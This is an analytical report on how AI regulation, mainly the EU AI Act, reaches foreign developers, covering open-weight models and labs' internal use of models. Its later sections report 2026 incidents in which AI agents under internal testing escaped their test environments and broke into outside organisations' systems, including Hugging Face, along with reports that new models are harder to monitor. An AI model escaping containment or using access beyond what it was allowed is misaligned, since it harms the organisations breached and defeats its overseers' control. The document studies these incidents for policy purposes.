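Some developers have kept products out of Europe without being ordered to. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment there. That September it released Llama 3.2, a family of open-weight models whose licence withheld the multimodal versions from people living in the EU and companies based there. Meta put the same exclusion in the licence for Llama 4 in April 2025. Europeans could still use products that other companies had built with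 the models.

Meta complained mainly about data protection, since it had just paused training on Europeans' posts. But it did not exclude Britain, which has kept nearly the same data protection law. It also released the text-only models in the EU, although the AI Act covers text models too. Meta was campaigning for looser European rules at the time, and in September 2024 Mark Zuckerberg signed an open letter with other executives calling for more regulatory certainty. Excluding the EU may have reflected a real legal risk, but it also supported that campaign.

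Other products arrived late.

| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Delay | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Almost 4 months | Privacy questions from the Irish regulator |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Almost 18 months | Privacy rules on training with users' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | The Digital Markets Act |

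Google's reason is the easiest to believe, because the Irish regulator said publicly that Google had not yet answered its questions. Google then gave users more information and control before launching Bard in Europe.

Meta had argued that its assistant would be second-rate in Europe if it could not learn from Europeans' posts. Yet it launched the assistant there two months before it resumed training on those posts. Meta could therefore launch without that data, though it may have hoped for a better product.

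Apple said that the DMA, which requires it to let competitors' products work with its own, could force it to weaken users' privacy and security. Consistent with this explanation, Apple offered the features from the start on Macs in the EU, which the DMA's rules did not cover. But it released the iPhone version in Europe without any change in the law. The same update added French, German, Italian and Spanish worldwide, so some of the delay was probably due to ordinary translation work.

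### Who signed the EU's code of practice

In July 2025, shortly before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer that does not sign must show that it complies in some other way.

The first list of signatories to the code had more than two dozen names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the copyright rules as overreach. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

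It is hard to tell how much the signatories changed their practices. The safety chapter requires developers of the most advanced models to write a plan for managing severe risks, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published such plans by May 2024. Meta published one in February 2025 without signing the code. The larger addition is a report on each advanced model, which goes to the AI Office and may never become public. Unlike the AI Office, outsiders usually can't see whether a developer tested more thoroughly because of the code.

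A separate code on labelling AI-generated content attracted more than 180 signatories, including OpenAI. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, describes OpenAI's two labelling methods. One attaches a record of a file's origin, and the other hides a watermark in the content. OpenAI has extended its labelling to audio and plans to cover text later. It has attached origin records to images since early 2024, before the AI Act became law, so the EU's rules can't be the only reason for its labelling.

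### The first requests under the AI Act

In August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal information requests to more than 30 providers. Some concerned safety and security, and the rest concerned copyright and transparency. Most went to companies that were not already in informal contact with the Office, according to Cornelißen. A request therefore does not necessarily mean that the Office suspects a company of breaking the rules. The Commission has not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one.

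Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The requests showed that it now expected developers to have prepared their documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the code or followed its three chapters in another way. Developers of models that pose systemic risk received extra questions.

As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have fined anyone or ordered changes to a model under these powers. Only about three months had passed since the first requests, so it is too early to tell much about how the Commission will use the powers. The clearest effect so far is that developers have had to prepare paperwork.

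### The responses compared

The table sorts the main responses by outcome. One developer can appear several times, because it may accept one demand and refuse another.

| Outcome | What the developer did | Time from the first official step |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance everywhere | OpenAI gave some of its new privacy information to users outside Europe | 29 days |
| Separate version | OpenAI added an objection form for the EU | 29 days |
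| Separate version | DeepSeek wrote Korean privacy terms | About 3 months |
| Separate version | DeepSeek added warnings in Italian | Under 13 months |
| Separate version | X stopped using disputed European posts to train Grok | About a month after the regulator went to court |
| Withdrawal | OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy, then returned | 1 or 2 days |
| Withdrawal | Meta withheld multimodal models from EU licensees | No order |
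| Evasion | DeepSeek removed its app in Italy but kept its website open | 1 day |
| No change | DeepSeek kept storing Europeans' data in China | None in the first year |
| No change | Clearview kept its European photographs | None in more than 4 years |

Describing DeepSeek's response as evasion is a judgement. The company may have believed that a website available worldwide did not put it in the Italian market, but Italians could still use the service after the company said it was not operating there.

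Most of the changes were to notices, settings and access, which a developer can alter in days. X and, for a time, Meta also changed what they trained on, but each had an Irish subsidiary and was using its own users' posts. No regulator in these cases made a foreign developer retrain a finished model.

### Why famous cases can mislead

These cases became well known because a regulator banned a popular product or a company openly defied an order. Less dramatic reviews may change more products than bans do, but few people outside the industry hear about them. For example, the Korean commission spent about five months inspecting six major AI services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, before it examined DeepSeek, as Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* reports. Small developers that decide not to enter a country because of its rules are even harder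 to count.

Regulators and companies also choose which successes to publicise. The Korean commission presented its handling of DeepSeek in a November 2025 competition for good public administration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*. The commission therefore had good reason to emphasise what DeepSeek had fixed.

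Some changes would have happened without any order. OpenAI was growing fast and had millions of European users, so it would probably have opened an office in Europe anyway. It registered its Irish company on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian ban. But the Cross-Border Data Forum credits regulatory pressure with helping to bring OpenAI and other developers to Europe, and says they would not have set up there voluntarily.

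The evidence that a country's demand caused a change is stronger when the two closely match. According to AGCM, DeepSeek had never adapted its website for a particular country before it promised Italy a translated version. During the Korean inspection, it also stopped sending Korean users' prompts to Volcano, after the commission had objected to that practice. There is no other obvious reason for either change at that time.

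## What market rules miss: downloadable models and use inside foreign laboratories

Regulators in Italy and South Korea got OpenAI and DeepSeek to change their services by barring them from the country or threatening to do so. That threat is much weaker once a developer has published a model's weights, because people can keep using their copies. It may not apply at all to a model its developer uses only inside its own laboratory. Both problems became more urgent in 2026, when open-weight models came close to the best closed ones and AI agents being tested in American laboratories got into other organisations' computers.

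### Who is responsible for a model anyone can download

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a model or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a download as one way of placing a model on the market. A Chinese developer that lets Europeans download its model for free is therefore a provider, even if it has no office or paying customers in Europe.

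Some developers exclude the EU in their licence, as Meta did with Llama 4. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that builds such a model into a product it sells in the EU counts as the model's provider. The guidelines are only the Commission's reading of the Act, and the Court of Justice could reject it.

Under the Act, providers of open-source models don't have to keep technical documentation for regulators or write documentation for firms that build on the model. Providers outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. To qualify for these exemptions, a provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets people use, change and share it for free. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

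These exemptions do not apply to models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The provider of an open model in this class has the same obligations as the provider of a closed one.

The law is therefore strictest for the open models most likely to cause serious harm, but an order to withdraw such a model can do little more than make the developer delete the download page. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the risk of misuse from dangerous open-weight models as "persistent and irreversible". The duty to protect a model against theft also achieves little when the developer gives the weights away.

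The Commission has more leverage before the weights are public. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, began selling access to its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). During those 12 days, Moonshot could have lost European sales if it refused a request for safety tests. But 12 days is very little time for a regulator to ask for tests, let alone judge the results.

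### Who is responsible for a modified copy

A company that modifies an open model becomes the provider of the new version only if its changes use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The Commission set this threshold high so that small firms could adapt models without taking on a large developer's duties. Even a company that exceeds it only has to document its own changes.

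Suppose a developer trains an open model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and someone else removes its safeguards with a fine-tuning run of 10²¹. The modifier would have to use 10,000 times as much computing power to count as a provider, so it has none of a provider's duties, although its version may be far more dangerous than the original. A regulator can probably ask no more of the original developer than to have foreseen the change.

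A rule that applied to anyone who removed a model's safeguards would target the danger better than one based on computing power. It would still be hard to enforce, because people can post modified weights anonymously.

### Hosts and businesses are easier to find

A Brussels printer needed paper, a press and workers for every reprint, and a smuggler then had to carry the books into France. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, and the file doesn't pass through customs.

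Running a leading model is expensive. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because it had run out of computing capacity. Few people could run a model this large at home, so most of its users will rent access from a company that hosts it in a data centre. A state can require a host with local servers or customers to check who is using the model, filter dangerous requests or stop offering it. The AI Act has no importer or distributor role for general-purpose models, so the EU would probably need a new law to impose these duties on hosts.

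App stores are less useful for enforcing rules on downloadable models. Apple or Google can remove a developer's own chatbot app, but this does not affect the model's weights or other companies' products that use them.

Regulators can also enforce rules on businesses that build on a downloaded model. A bank that uses one to decide on loans will have to meet the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems once they apply, wherever the model came from. The bank can't hide its product the way a reader could hide a smuggled novel, because customers see it and can complain.

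Business use is likely to grow. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that models such as Kimi K3 can now do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's business so large. But a state that relies on hosts will gradually lose control of any given capability. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models' performance within a year, after which a person who wants the capability no longer needs a host.

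### How far open models trail closed ones

The size of the gap depends on what researchers measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page also gives separate figures for cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. AISI's estimate for the same capabilities is lower than its earlier estimate of six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

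| Estimate | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo, general ability | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January, general ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |

All these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Some open models may have scored higher on the public questions partly because they had seen them during training.

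### Why a short gap weakens a ban

Suppose a developer releases a closed model in January, and the Commission immediately orders it off the EU market because it is too good at breaking into computers. If the estimates for cyber are right, an open model could match that ability between May and August, and criminals could then run the open model without safeguards. The ban would delay them by a few months at most, and less if they could reach the closed model from outside the EU.

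Legal proceedings can easily take longer than Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 93 days. By 5 December, 103 days after its first formal requests, the AI Office had apparently not opened a formal case against anyone.

A ban could also hurt the people it aims to protect. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before attackers get similar abilities. If the EU barred its own companies from a closed model, they would lose much of that time. An order meant to prevent hacking should therefore let vetted defenders keep using the model, as the United States did in June when it restored some access to Mythos 5.

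Banning open models as well would also take them away from defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic quoted in the article thinks this benefit is overstated, because a criminal gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Epoch AI's tests of a newer version, GLM-5.3, support his concern. The model turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

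This gap in market rules matters less if the problem is reliability. A hospital that loses access to a closed model because the model's patient assessments are inaccurate can't lawfully replace it with an equally inaccurate open one, and a regulator can check which model the hospital uses.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

Developers often use a model themselves before they sell it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. The paper also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. A developer's staff may use an unreleased model to write code or help train its successor.

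Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Yet the Commission told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers of advanced models have duties "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". These positions are compatible if the developer later sells the model in Europe, because it must then be able to show that it managed the risks from the start. They are harder to reconcile while the model is still in the laboratory, and hardest if the developer never releases it.

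Pistillo argues that the Act could cover some models that a developer never sells. His main argument has three steps:

1. An AI system is a model combined with the software and permissions it needs to do a job, and developers usually need such a system to make a model useful to their staff.
2. The Act applies when a developer puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it for the developer's own use in the Union.
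3. Recital 97 treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

If OpenAI built a programming assistant in San Francisco and let its Dublin staff use it, the Act might therefore apply to the model inside it. Pistillo thinks the Act might apply even if staff in Europe only used the results of a system that runs abroad.

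Recital 97 also exempts from the duties a model that a developer uses for purely internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. An assistant that schedules meetings would probably qualify, but one that writes much of the code for the next commercial model probably would not.

Pistillo considers the question open. His argument relies on a recital, so it has the same weakness as the claim that recital 106 covers copying in Texas. A developer could also avoid the issue by keeping the system, and perhaps its results, away from European staff.

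Article 2(6) adds an exemption for models developed and used only for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, borrowing a distinction from EU chemicals law between small experiments under controlled conditions and research to improve a product. On this reading, a small model built to study deception would be exempt, but a system that speeds up the training of the next commercial model would not. *Red Teaming AI Policy*, by Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), warns that companies may stretch the exemption. It gives the example of Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under an exception for scientific research.

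California's SB 53 avoids the problem by requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. California can enforce this rule at home because several leading laboratories are there.

### The 2026 incidents as a test

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reported that models they were testing internally had gained access to outside organisations' systems. Besides the July break-in at Hugging Face, models from Anthropic and Google each got into three organisations.

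The Commission says it already has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Lawyers quoted in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) respond that the research exemption puts testing outside the Act. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares there was no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market.

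The exemption may apply to some models and not others, because it covers only testing before a model goes on the market. A developer that retests a model it already sells in Europe can't easily rely on it. Stan reports that one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, the Commission has a stronger case about it than about an unreleased model.

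OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily given documents to the AI Office. According to Constantin, who cites Euronews, the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. She reports that in its first requests to developers of advanced models, the Office asked, among other things, whether they run those models in environments the models cannot escape.

Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January, five or six months after the Hugging Face incident.

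The Commission already considers at least one testing incident to be covered by the Act. Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had failed to submit a required report about models that escaped a test in May. But the Commission's enforcement powers only began in August, and no court has examined its view.

OpenAI and Anthropic have good reasons to answer regulators' questions, whatever the courts eventually decide. Both sell widely in Europe and have signed the code of practice, which commits them to assess risks throughout a model's life and to continue developing it only if they find those risks acceptable. A laboratory that sold nothing in Europe and had signed nothing could ignore them, as Clearview ignored its fines.

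### Remedies, and who would have to help

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that restricting a model's sale was one of the strongest tools in the Act. But a developer could respond that it had shut down the model and was now using a different one. He wants regulators to clarify which precautions they can demand, possibly including cutting a model off from the internet until the developer fixes its safety problems. If the developer sells in Europe, the Commission could back such a demand with the threat of exclusion.

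Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office already has the legal powers but needs more staff, expertise and political support. The civil society groups behind the November open letter want the Commission to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They also support Canada's proposed international board.

Victims could sue, but under the EU's Product Liability Directive a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori questions whether a developer should avoid liability just by saying it didn't want its agent to escape, or whether courts should examine what it did to prevent the escape. A stricter rule would give developers a reason to contain their tests better without officials having to enter a laboratory.

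| Gap | Remedy | Help needed from the producer's state |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Duties on cloud hosts and business users | None, if they have a local presence |
| Open weights | Use the months before open models catch up to repair weaknesses | None, unless it cuts off access to closed models |
| Open weights | Safety tests before the weights become public | Essential if the developer doesn't need the home state's market |
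| Internal use | Amend the AI Act to cover it expressly | None to pass the law; essential against a developer with no European business |
| Internal use | Damages for victims of escaped agents | None if the developer has local assets; otherwise its courts must enforce the judgment |
| Both | Inspections inside the laboratory | Essential unless the developer agrees |

Among the countries where models are developed, China matters most for open weights, since the developers of Kimi and GLM are based there. A Chinese rule requiring tests before release would do more than any European order withdrawing a model after release. The United States matters most for internal use, since all three companies in the 2026 incidents are based there. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk, but The Next Web reports that it did not cover open models as of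 August.
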